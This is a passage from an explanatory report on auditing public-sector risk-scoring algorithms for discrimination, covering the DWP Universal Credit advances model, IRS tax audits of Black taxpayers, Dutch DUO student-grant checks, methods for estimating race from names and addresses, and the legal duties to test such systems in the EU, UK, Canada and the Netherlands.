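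DWP redacted the details, so Computer Weekly could not tell which age groups or nationalities the model referred more often. Statistical significance did not show whether the differences were more than trivial, since even a trivial difference can be significant with hundreds of thousands of requests, and readers had no other way to tell.

### How the 2025 assessment measured disparity

In July 2025 DWP published an assessment with actual figures, covering requests from April 2024 to March 2025. Where someone had asked for more than one advance, the analysts picked one request at random so that repeat applicants would not distort the results. They then compared groups on two measures:

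- **Risking disparity** compares the share of each group's requests that the model flags as high risk. This is the group's selection rate.
- **Outcome disparity** compares the share of each group's flagged requests that staff then refuse. This is precision, if the staff are right.

For both measures, the analysts divided each group's rate by the rate for the largest group. They called a result "notable" if the ratio fell outside 0.80 to 1.25, the four-fifths rule with its upper limit. This avoids the main weakness of the 2024 analysis, because a difference has to be large as well as statistically significant to count.

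DWP considers a result good when the two measures are consistent. If the model flags a group more often and staff also uphold more of those flags, the model may be responding to a real difference in fraud. The department adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high rate of fraudulent requests in a group's name doesn't mean its real members commit more fraud.

Age was the only protected characteristic in the assessment, and it was available because everyone gives a date of birth. Universal Credit claimants can also fill in an optional equality questionnaire, but DWP uses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant claimants have answered, not counting "prefer not to say". Too few of the claimants flagged by the model had answered. The threshold is useful because people who answer may differ from those who don't, but DWP will not test for bias by race, sex or religion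 as long as too few flagged claimants answer.

The assessment also covered nationality, joint claims by couples and reported illness, which DWP described as non-protected characteristics. It had reasons for the last two, since a couple who claim together may not be married and an illness may not meet the legal definition of disability. The case for nationality is weaker because section 9 of the Equality Act defines race, a protected characteristic, as including nationality.

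### The figures and two ways to read them

A figure of 2.00 in this table means the rate was twice that of the comparison group. Every difference is statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals.

| Group | Compared with | Flagged by the model | Flags upheld by staff | DWP's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
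| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

The figure of 49.24 is large but applies to few people. Those aged 66 or over, who can get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after a move from tax credits, made up 0.1% of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 matters more. The model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but staff upheld their flags only slightly more than half as often.

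DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It argued that a person always makes the decision, that the model finds fraud far better than random checks do, and that genuine claimants wait a median of only one extra day. But it admitted that the model worked less well than expected for some age groups, and decided to retrain it to reduce the differences by age and nationality.

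A critic can accept these figures and still reject the conclusion. Human review and short delays limit the harm from a wrong flag, but they don't justify wrongly flagging people in their late fifties more often than people in their late thirties. The median also doesn't show how long the longest waits were, and up to half of the approved claimants may have waited more than a day. DWP did not say in advance what result would make it stop using the model, which the Public Law Project had already complained about. The 2025 assessment does not resolve that complaint, because the department found disparities far outside its own limits and still reported minimal concern.

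The consistency test is also weak, because it checks only whether both figures are on the same side of 1. Couples pass because both of their figures are below 1. But the model flags couples almost as often as it flags single claimants, and staff uphold the flags on couples only about a quarter as often. If the standard were equal precision, this would be one of the worst results in the table.

Staff upheld about the same share of flags for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, so by the same standard this result would be one of the best. DWP nevertheless listed it among the inconsistencies. As with the COMPAS reoffending score, whether the system appears biased depends on the measure used.

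### Honest claimants who are flagged

Neither of DWP's measures gives the false positive rate, the share of honest claimants whom the model flags. For a fraud check this is arguably the most important figure, and it is the one Amsterdam tried to equalise. The published ratios allow a rough estimate. Let *R* be a group's relative likelihood of being flagged, *U* its relative likelihood of having a flag upheld, and *p* the share of flags upheld in the comparison group. The group's relative likelihood of being flagged and then approved is

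*R* × (1 − *Up*) ÷ (1 − *p*).

DWP has not published *p*, but when *U* is below 1 the result can't be lower than *R*. A request from a non-UK national was therefore at least 2.27 times as likely as one from a UK national to be flagged and then approved. A request from someone aged 55 to 65 was at least 2.80 times as likely to be flagged and then approved as one from someone aged 35 to 44. If staff upheld 20% of flags in the younger group, it was 3.1 times as likely.

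Couples could also be worse off than the assessment suggests. If staff upheld more than about 21% of flags on single claimants, couples were more likely than single claimants to be flagged and then approved, even though the model flagged couples less often overall.

These ratios use all requests as the denominator, whereas a false positive rate uses only honest ones. The difference is small if fraud is rare in both groups. A bigger problem is that the calculation treats every staff decision as correct. If staff were more willing to refuse non-UK nationals, they would uphold a larger share of the flags on those requests, and the model would look more accurate than it is.

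### The random control group

DWP mixes a control group in with the flagged requests, including a random sample of requests the model rated low risk. This guards against bias among staff and lets DWP estimate how much fraud the model misses.

DWP combines these low-risk requests with a random sample of high-risk ones "in equal proportions". This presumably means that it samples the same fraction of each group, so that the combined sample represents all requests. It can't mean that half the sample is high-risk, because DWP reports that fraud is 2.9 times as common among high-risk requests as in the combined sample, and with a half-and-half sample that ratio could not exceed 2.

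With a control group, an agency can calculate false positive rates and coverage for each group of claimants. Suppose a group makes 10,000 requests and the model flags 1,000, of which staff refuse 300. Staff also check 500 of the 9,000 low-risk requests and refuse 40, or 8%. This suggests that about 720 of the low-risk requests are fraudulent, for a total of about 1,020. The model would then have wrongly flagged 700 of the 8,980 honest requests, a false positive rate of 7.8%, and found 300 of the 1,020 fraudulent ones, a coverage of 29%.

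DWP could do the same for each age group and nationality using the checks it already runs, but its assessment uses the control group only to judge the model as a whole. Small samples may be one obstacle. In the example, 40 refusals out of 500 give a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 11%, and a small group would have far fewer checks, so its interval would be wider. To get enough checks on people over 66, the department might have to review every request they make.

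The published figures limit the model's overall coverage. The over-66s were 49.24 times as likely to be flagged as people aged 35 to 44, and no group can have more than 100% of its requests flagged, so the model flagged at most 2.0% of the younger group's requests. The rate for people aged 55 to 65 was at most 5.7%, and every other group under 66 had a lower one. The model therefore flagged fewer than 6% of requests overall. Coverage equals the selection rate times precision divided by the need rate, so it was at most about 2.9 × 6%, or 17%, which means the model misses at least five in six of the requests that staff would refuse if they checked everyone.

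A random sample can also provide better training data. Amsterdam trained Smart Check only on people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate. If the city had also investigated a few applicants at random, the model could have learned from people who did not already look suspicious. But some honest people would then have faced an investigation by chance, perhaps with an unannounced home visit.

### What the model has saved

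Whether a disparity is justified depends partly on what the system achieves. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) credits the model with helping to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud. But in a December 2025 letter to the Public Accounts Committee, DWP put the model's direct savings at less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 flagged requests that staff refused. DWP argued that improvements to its controls as a whole had indirectly prevented much more fraud. This is plausible if fraudsters stop trying, but the effect can't be credited to the model alone.

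Small savings make it harder to argue that the disparities are necessary, especially if a retrained model or another control could save as much with smaller disparities. They don't make the model unlawful or useless. The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, told Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, that the case showed that departments need to be open about machine learning if they want the public's trust.

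### Retraining and the next models

DWP promised to repeat its analysis after retraining the model, to see whether the disparities had shrunk. It does not seem to have published a result yet. In August 2026, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, by the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights, still referred to the July 2025 assessment. The IMA concluded that the model did not put EU citizens at increased risk of disadvantage, and took no further action. Readers can't confirm this conclusion from the public figures, which combine EU citizens with all other non-UK nationals.

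In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and the rates by protected characteristic. The government replied that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

This answer may be literally correct even if the advances model is still running. The model flags requests for an advance, which DWP treats separately from the benefit claim, and sends them to staff who decide on payment, not to fraud investigators. But a reader could easily conclude that no AI model affects who faces a fraud check, which would be wrong if DWP still uses the model. DWP had published most of the ratios for 2024–25, so it could at least have pointed to them.

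By October 2025 DWP had deployed one machine-learning model and had four more in development or testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). On 19 November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to help choose which Universal Credit claims to review. DWP said staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that it could disadvantage some claimants.

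These reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, affect far more people than the advances model seems to. The Department for Work and Pensions started them in 2022 and had examined over a million claims by March 2025, according to its *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a claim can also be wrong because the person receives too little, so a review can help the claimant. An auditor would therefore have to separate reviews that raise a payment from those that cut it.

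Even so, staff found errors in only 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25. A model that selected claims more accurately could spare many people with correct claims from review. To find out whether it spares some groups more than others, DWP would need to count the correct claims it reviews in each group and keep reviewing some claims at random for comparison.

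## Audits with missing group data or limited access

Many agencies can't compare results by ethnicity because they don't record it or, like DWP, have too few answers to an optional questionnaire. Outside auditors may also lack access to the algorithm's scores and the agency's decisions. Auditors can still check for discrimination, but the methods available to them can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is.

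### Four substitutes for missing group data

Linking an agency's records to those of a national statistics office is often the most accurate option. The agency supplies its list of cases, the office matches them to its population register, and the auditor receives only totals for each group. Nobody at the agency learns any individual's background. But registers may record country of birth instead of ethnicity. In Dutch statistics, a person with two Dutch-born parents counts as having no migration background, even if all four grandparents were immigrants.

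An agency can also ask a sample of people how they identify, since their own answers are the best evidence of this. But if people the agency wrongly investigated are less willing to answer, the sample will understate how often wrongful investigations happen.

An auditor without personal data on ethnicity can use area averages. The auditor compares how often an algorithm selects people in different places, then checks whether the places with high rates have large minority populations. This method can mislead, because the people selected in a mostly Black county may not be its Black residents.

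The fourth option is to estimate each person's race from their name and address. Companies rarely do this. One reason, according to people Andrus and colleagues interviewed, is that privacy law might require a company to show customers what it had guessed about them.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method starts with the racial make-up of the whole population and adjusts it for a person's surname and neighbourhood. Suppose that:

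- 12% of the population is Black, so the starting odds that a person is Black are 12 to 88.
- The person's surname is four times as common among Black people as among others.
- The share of all Black people who live in the person's neighbourhood is three times the share of all other people who live there.

Multiplying these gives odds of 12/88 × 4 × 3 = 1.64, or a probability of 1.64 ÷ 2.64 = 62%. The multiplication treats the surname and the address as independent evidence. The two often overlap, for instance because relatives live near each other, and the method then counts some evidence twice.

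Even a good estimate can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose a tax agency has 20,000 taxpayers. Half have an 80% estimated chance of being Black and half have a 20% chance, and both estimates are right on average. The agency's tax audits fall like this:

| Estimated chance of being Black | Tax audits of Black taxpayers | Tax audits of others | All tax audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 288 of 8,000 (3.6%) | 32 of 2,000 (1.6%) | 320 of 10,000 (3.2%) |
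| 20% | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 80 of 8,000 (1.0%) | 140 of 10,000 (1.4%) |

The researcher sees only the first and last columns, and can use them in at least three ways:

| Method | Rate for Black taxpayers | Rate for others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 3.48% | 1.12% | 2.36 points |
| Treat everyone above 50% as Black | 3.20% | 1.40% | 1.80 points |
| Weight each person by the estimate | 2.84% | 1.76% | 1.08 points |
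| Fit a straight line | 3.80% | 0.80% | 3.00 points |

Weighting counts each person in the top row as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black taxpayer. Some tax audits of Black people therefore count towards the non-Black audit rate, and the estimated gap shrinks by more than half.

The straight line rises by 1.8 points between estimates of 20% and 80%, which implies a gap of 3.0 points between 0% and 100%. This overstates the gap because the agency in the example selects everyone in the top row 0.6 points more often, whatever their race, perhaps because their neighbourhoods are poorer. Using the line this way wrongly treats that difference as due to race.

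### The US tax audit study

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record race either. Access to its data improved after President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess their effect on racial equity, according to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*. Treasury economists then worked with university researchers on anonymised returns.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, analysed about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year and 780,000 tax audits. They estimated each taxpayer's chance of being Black from first name, surname and census block group (an area of 600 to 3,000 people). All three were available for 73% of returns, and for the rest they used whichever of the three they had.

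Their main advance was to show when the weighted estimate and the straight line give a lower and an upper limit. If *Y* is whether the IRS audits a return, *B* is whether the taxpayer is Black and *b* is the estimated probability, then

weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] ÷ Var(*B*)

line gap = true gap + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] ÷ Var(*b*).

The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimate, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, it audits those with higher estimates more often. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two results. In the worked example, the corrections are 1.28 and 0.64 points, so the true gap of 2.36 points lies between 1.08 and 3.00.

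To test these conditions on people whose race was known, the team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter registration records in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Both covariances were positive, and records from six other states gave similar results. Registered voters may differ from other taxpayers, but without such evidence researchers could conclude very little from the data. An older method that makes fewer assumptions could not even establish which group the IRS audited more.

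The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. The overall audit rate was 0.54%. Results for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

About 70% of the gap came from differences in audit rates among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low and moderate incomes. Other reasonable ways of dividing up the gap put this share anywhere from 32% to 83%. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. About a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audits claimants more than most people. The gap was widest among unmarried men with dependants, at more than four percentage points.

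Most of these tax audits are letters asking for documents. About two-thirds take place before the IRS pays the refund, so a family may have to wait for money it is counting on. A claimant who doesn't reply usually loses the credit.

### How the choice of target produced the disparity

The IRS selects most EITC returns for audit automatically and without using race. To find out why audit rates still differed so much by race, Elzayn's team needed to know how much tax people owed when the IRS had not selected them on suspicion. They used 71,878 returns that the IRS had chosen at random for research and checked almost line by line.

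Black claimants did tend to underreport more tax. But the IRS audited them more often than other claimants even when both had underreported similar amounts. The researchers then simulated different ways of choosing the same share of EITC returns, 1.45%:

| Returns selected | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
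| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The figures for Black and other claimants are weighted estimates, so they probably understate the gaps. The IRS keeps its models secret, but according to public documents, the main one is meant to flag people who don't qualify for credits. The simulated model with that target came close to the actual results.

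The target matters because people make different kinds of errors. Black claimants more often claimed a child who did not meet the rules, which can cost them a large credit. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, since an adult who helps raise an unmarried partner's child often can't claim the child. The largest sums of unpaid tax came from people who hid business income and so appeared poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

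The choice of target doesn't explain all of the disparity, because the predictions also made it worse. With credits as the target, selecting by prediction produced a gap of 1.75 points, compared with 1.08 points when the simulation used actual overclaims. One possible cause is that the birth records used to check a child's parentage lack the father's details more often when a Black taxpayer claims the child.

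Selecting returns for total underreporting would also make audits more expensive. The IRS spends about $370 auditing an EITC return with substantial business income and $23 auditing any other EITC return. The share of selected returns with such income would rise from 3% to 93%, raising the average cost of an audit from roughly $33 to $345. With a fixed staff, the IRS would have to audit fewer people. But the returns selected for total underreporting contained about $4,200 more in errors on average. Although the IRS might not collect all of that, the usual defence of a disparity, that removing it would let more tax go unpaid, is weak here.

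The new target would reverse the gap in rates rather than close it, because other claimants owe more of the largest sums. The study is also less conclusive about high earners. Staff select more of those cases by hand, so Elzayn and colleagues could not rule out that staff treated Black taxpayers differently.

### What the IRS has changed

The IRS (2023) told the Senate Finance Committee in September 2023 that its own work had validated the study's general findings. It promised to audit fewer EITC returns and change how it selected them.

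*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a progress check by the Treasury's inspectors at TIGTA, found that the division handling most EITC audits opened 86,521 of them in the 2024 fiscal year, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. The IRS had also introduced a new scoring model and planned two pilots. One would use machine learning to find every kind of EITC error, and the other would look for false business expenses, as the study had suggested. Officials had filled in many missing parental records, but fathers' details were still missing more often for Black and Hispanic families.

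Cutting the number of audits reduces the harm but does not necessarily make selection fairer. If the IRS halved its audits of every group, Black claimants would still be about three to four times as likely as other claimants to be audited. TIGTA found that the IRS had no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its selections every year.

*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a second review, by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found a problem with how the IRS judges its models. The IRS aims for a low "no-change rate", the share of tax audits that bring in nothing extra. If a taxpayer doesn't answer the letter, the IRS removes the credit and counts the case as a success. IRS officials said Black taxpayers were more likely not to respond. The agency may therefore be learning to select people who don't answer letters, including some who were entitled to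 the money. GAO also found risk scores that varied by sex and that nobody had updated since 2001.

GAO made six recommendations, including that the IRS calculate the no-change rate without these cases. The IRS accepted all six, but GAO still lists them as open, and its latest progress notes are from January 2025.

The IRS does not seem to have published results showing whether its new model narrowed the racial gap. The agency has since lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and its audits collected $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. In September, Hood (2026) reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers.

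### Dutch student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, the education agency DUO used a simple scoring rule to decide whose address to check. The rule gave more points to students who were younger, in vocational education or living near their parents. Staff then reviewed the cases and chose which students to visit at home.

Journalists raised concerns in 2023 after speaking to 32 lawyers who had represented accused students. Of the lawyers' 376 cases, 97% involved students from ethnic minorities (DutchNews.nl, 2023). This was good reason to investigate, but the figure does not measure disparity because students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of the students DUO checked.

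The first official investigation had no data on students' backgrounds. It relied on substitutes such as surnames and neighbourhoods, and still found indirect discrimination. Statistics Netherlands then supplied totals by country of origin to Algorithm Audit, a foundation that was reviewing the process for DUO. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports the results for students with a non-European migration background:

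- The scoring rule was twice as likely to label them high-risk as students of Dutch descent.
- Staff selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often as other students.
- Even among students with low risk scores, staff selected them 1.8 times as often.

The minister said the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought". This fits the worked example, in which uncertain guesses about race usually make a gap look smaller than it is.

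The much larger disparity in home visits could have arisen without prejudice among staff. For example, staff considered fraud less likely in student houses, where students with a migration background were less likely to live, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024).

Totals were enough to audit the scoring rule because it used only three characteristics. Everyone with the same type of education, age band and distance band got the same score. An auditor who knows how many students of each background are in each of the 160 combinations can calculate how often the rule flagged each group, without knowing any student's background. The results contain a little error because Statistics Netherlands rounds its figures to the nearest ten and withholds those for groups of fewer than ten. The method would not work for a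 model with hundreds of inputs, where nearly everyone has a different combination.

In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) used the same case to test what an auditor could find without group data. Their program sorts people into clusters with similar characteristics, repeatedly splitting the cluster in which the outcome varies most. To avoid false alarms, it forms the clusters on 80% of the data and tests them on the other 20%, requiring stronger evidence when there are more clusters. In simulations with no real bias, skipping either safeguard led to false findings.

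For 214,599 students in 2014, the program produced three clusters. The researchers used the official statistics only afterwards, to estimate the last column:

| Cluster | Share of students | Labelled high-risk | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
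| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |

The clusters pointed to the right students, but they mostly rediscovered the rule, which openly gave points for vocational education and for living near one's parents. Only the official statistics showed that this was also a disparity by migration background. Clusters are also too coarse to measure it well. If background made no difference within each cluster, these figures would imply that students with a non-European background were about 1.5 times as likely as everyone else to be high-risk, less than the reported factor of two. (The two figures use slightly different comparison groups.)

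None of this work could compare false positive rates, because DUO had reviewed only 3,179 of the nearly 300,000 students in the data. Even those reviews may contain errors, because DUO lost one in four of the court cases that students brought and could take away a grant based on a few conversations with neighbours.

The government suspended the scoring rule and chose home visits at random, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*. In 2024 it apologised for indirect discrimination and set aside €61 million in compensation. That November, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had broken the GDPR. DUO had scored more than 350,000 students without ever evaluating how its algorithm worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024).

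The case has also added to a wider debate about profiling. In June 2026, a state commission advised Dutch public services to stop all data-driven profiling, according to Cursor's *State Commission*. Random checks remove the bias from selection, but if the old rule had any predictive value, they also require visiting more honest students for each fraud found.

### How much data an auditor needs

DUO's auditors had totals, while the tax researchers had individual returns. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, simulated audits to see how such differences in access affect the results. Their auditors tried to measure whether an algorithm treated one group worse, for example whether a parole tool favoured white defendants, using four kinds of data:

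- **Complete individual records.** Auditors were very unlikely to understate or overstate a disparity.
- **Totals with random noise.** Small random changes to each published count make it harder to learn about any one person. Auditors could still measure several kinds of disparity accurately.
- **Individual records with some information removed.** Auditors could miss large disparities, especially if the data no longer matched what the algorithm used.
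- **Synthetic records.** A program generates artificial people who resemble the real ones. These data tended to hide disparities.

Noisy totals work better than detailed artificial records because a little noise barely changes the selection rate of a large group. If an algorithm selects 200 of 1,000 people in a group, adding or removing five from the number selected changes the rate by half a percentage point. In a group of 20, the same noise could make the result useless. A synthetic dataset can get the overall pattern right but lose the link between group membership and the algorithm's decisions, which is what the auditor wants to measure.

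Auditors can't use totals to look for causes or to examine groups that the agency didn't count. With only a table of tax audits by race, Elzayn and colleagues could not have found that the target mattered. The Oxford team therefore recommends publishing totals as a minimum and letting auditors analyse real records in a secure environment.

Zaccour and colleagues also conclude that people should take seriously any worrying disparity an audit finds using incomplete data, since missing data more often hide a disparity than exaggerate it. This rule of thumb is reasonable for the data they tested but less safe when an audit uses estimates of race, because the straight-line method can exaggerate a gap.

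### What journalists and campaigners found

Outsiders without an agency's cooperation have to work with whatever material they can obtain. Four investigations of welfare systems used very different material, and that material largely determined what each could establish.

Reporters had the most complete access in Rotterdam, where Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the city's fraud model and its training data. They published their analysis in March 2023. The model had ranked about 30,000 welfare recipients a year using 315 inputs, including age, sex, parenthood and command of Dutch. The reporters could run the model themselves, so they used paired-input tests, which showed that being a woman, having children or speaking little Dutch raised the score. The tests could not show whether the scores were accurate, because the training data, like Amsterdam's, came from past investigations. The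 city had suspended the model in 2021, after an outside review warned of possible bias.

Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet examined a model used by Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, without seeing the model itself. The agency refused to explain how it chose which parental benefit claims to investigate, arguing that disclosure would help people cheat. The reporters instead used data that a government inspectorate had collected on claims from 2017. The model had picked some of the claims and the rest were chosen at random, so the reporters could estimate how often it wrongly flagged each group. In November 2024, they reported that it disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. The agency, which was still using the system at the time, said it was lawful.

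La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained the code for old versions of the formula that the family benefits agency, CNAF, uses to score households for checks, but it had no records of decisions. It reported in 2023 that a low income, unemployment and receipt of minimum-income support all raised the score. An auditor can prove from code that a system counts such things against people, but can't measure its error rates. CNAF said it used the tool to find mistaken payments and that the tool did not discriminate. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the system, which was then still in use.

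Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, based its 2025 report *Suspicion by Design* mainly on internal documents from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). According to the group's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the department's analyses found disparities in several pilot tools as well as in its advances model. The group also says DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret and now withholds some information it used to disclose.

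The documents support the claim of widespread disparities better than the group's description of the models as "riddled with bias". For instance, DWP's published figures for the advances model show that it flagged people who reported an illness less often than those who did not. Heavy redaction again makes it hard to tell how large many other disparities are. Big Brother Watch wants DWP to stop using any tool with an unexplained disparity, but DWP concluded in its 2025 assessment that it was reasonable to keep using the advances model.

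## Legal duties to test and what governments publish

Most of the disparities found in welfare systems became public because journalists, campaigners or politicians pressed for them. Few laws require a public body to measure how an allocation algorithm treats different groups, and fewer require it to publish the result. These are the main rules as of December 2026:

| Rule | Who must act | Must they measure results by group? | What they publish | If they do nothing |
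|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, impact assessment | Public bodies using high-risk AI, from December 2027 | No, only describe groups and risks | A summary | Each country sets penalties |
| UK equality duty | Public authorities | Not expressly, but they must take reasonable steps to check | In England, nothing about a particular system | Someone can take them to court |
| UK transparency records | Mainly central government | No | A description of the system | No legal penalty |
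| Canada's directive | Federal departments | They must test for bias | Answers to a questionnaire | Internal government measures |
| Dutch algorithm register | Public bodies, as a matter of policy | No | A description of the system | No general penalty |
| US health rule on decision tools | Health bodies with federal funding | No, only make "reasonable efforts" on risk | Nothing | Federal investigation |
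| US policy on federal AI | Federal agencies | No longer expressly | A list of AI uses | The agency must stop using the system or get a waiver |

### The EU's impact assessment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits and essential services, and AI that triages emergency patients. The company or agency that develops such a system must examine its data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The developer must also include in the system's instructions, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups.

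A public body that uses the system has a separate duty to assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists what the assessment must describe: how the body will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, how people will oversee it, and what the body will do if the harm occurs. None of these items is a measured result, so a city could name migrants as an affected group and wrongful investigation as a risk without calculating how often the system wrongly flags migrants.

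The body must send the results to a national supervisor and put a summary in an EU database, most of which is public. It can reuse an assessment from a similar case or one carried out by the developer. It can also carry out a deeper assessment than the law requires. Gill-Pedro, a law scholar at Lund University, argues that a decision to do so falls outside the scope of EU law, so a company that wants to sell its system could not use EU law to challenge that decision.

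The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that introduces a benefits model in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged may not have to assess it for almost three years.

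Many allocation algorithms will never need an assessment. The Act does not treat a system as AI if it only applies rules that people wrote, which probably excludes the points rule that DUO, the Dutch education agency, used to choose students for address checks. A program that only schedules operating rooms is probably not high-risk, so the Act would not have required checks for many of the systems in Esnaashari and colleagues' sample.

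### Permission to use sensitive data

The July amendments also address the lack of data on ethnicity. Previously, the Act let developers of high-risk systems use special category data, such as data on race or religion, to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to the bodies that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, so public bodies are permitted to use the data well before they have any duty to assess their systems.

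To use this permission, an agency must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse, control and record access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It must also write down why it needed the data.

The condition on synthetic data should be possible to meet, since Zaccour and colleagues found that synthetic records tend to hide disparities. The ban on sharing is a bigger obstacle, because an outside auditor may be unable to see the records. An agency could avoid this problem by having a statistics office match the records and release only totals, as DUO did.

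Article 4a removes one excuse for not testing but adds little pressure to test. For public bodies that only use a system, the article by its own terms "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". Andrus and colleagues reported that company lawyers had advised against collecting the data needed to test for bias, and those lawyers could still consider that the safest course.

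### The UK equality duty and the face recognition ruling

Section 149 of Britain's Equality Act requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty applies to how an authority reaches a decision, so an authority that has properly considered the effects can still adopt a policy that leaves one group worse off.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal applied this duty to software. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition to find people on a watchlist. The court ruled against the police partly because they had never tried to satisfy themselves, through their own or independent tests, that the software did not have an unacceptable bias by race or sex. It did not find that the software was biased.

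The police had relied on arguments that other agencies also use. One was that the manufacturer would not reveal its training data, for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that it did not relieve the police of their own duty. Another was that officers checked each match before acting on it. The court did not consider that enough, since people make mistakes too. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also relies partly on human review to defend its advances model.

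The police had produced figures on the people the system flagged. But the system had deleted the data on everyone else it scanned, so nobody could compare the flagged people with the crowd. An agency that keeps records only of the people it selects has the same problem, because it can't calculate a selection rate or a false positive rate.

This ruling is the closest British law comes to a duty to test an algorithm for bias. It does not specify a measure, a sample size or an acceptable gap between groups. No court appears to have decided whether an agency meets the duty if it leaves race out of its tests because too few people answered a questionnaire. Enforcement usually depends on someone going to court, normally within three months of the decision they are challenging, and people who don't know that an algorithm flagged them are unlikely to bring a case.

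### Public registers in the UK, Canada and the Netherlands

Registers could help with this problem by letting people see which algorithms exist. The UK government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than law. A record describes a system's purpose, data, risks and oversight. By January 2025 there were only 33 records, according to the Public Accounts Committee.

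A record can be informative without including a bias check, as the one for the UK's organ-offering system shows.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to test the data for unintended bias before they launch a system that makes or supports decisions about people. They must also first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that sorts systems into four levels of impact, and publish the result. Higher levels require more safeguards, such as outside review.

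However, the questionnaire mainly records whether a department has a process. One question, for instance, is whether the department has documented how it will test its data for bias. A "yes" improves the department's score, but readers don't learn what the test found. The directive also covers only the federal government, so it does not apply to provincial services such as child welfare in Toronto.

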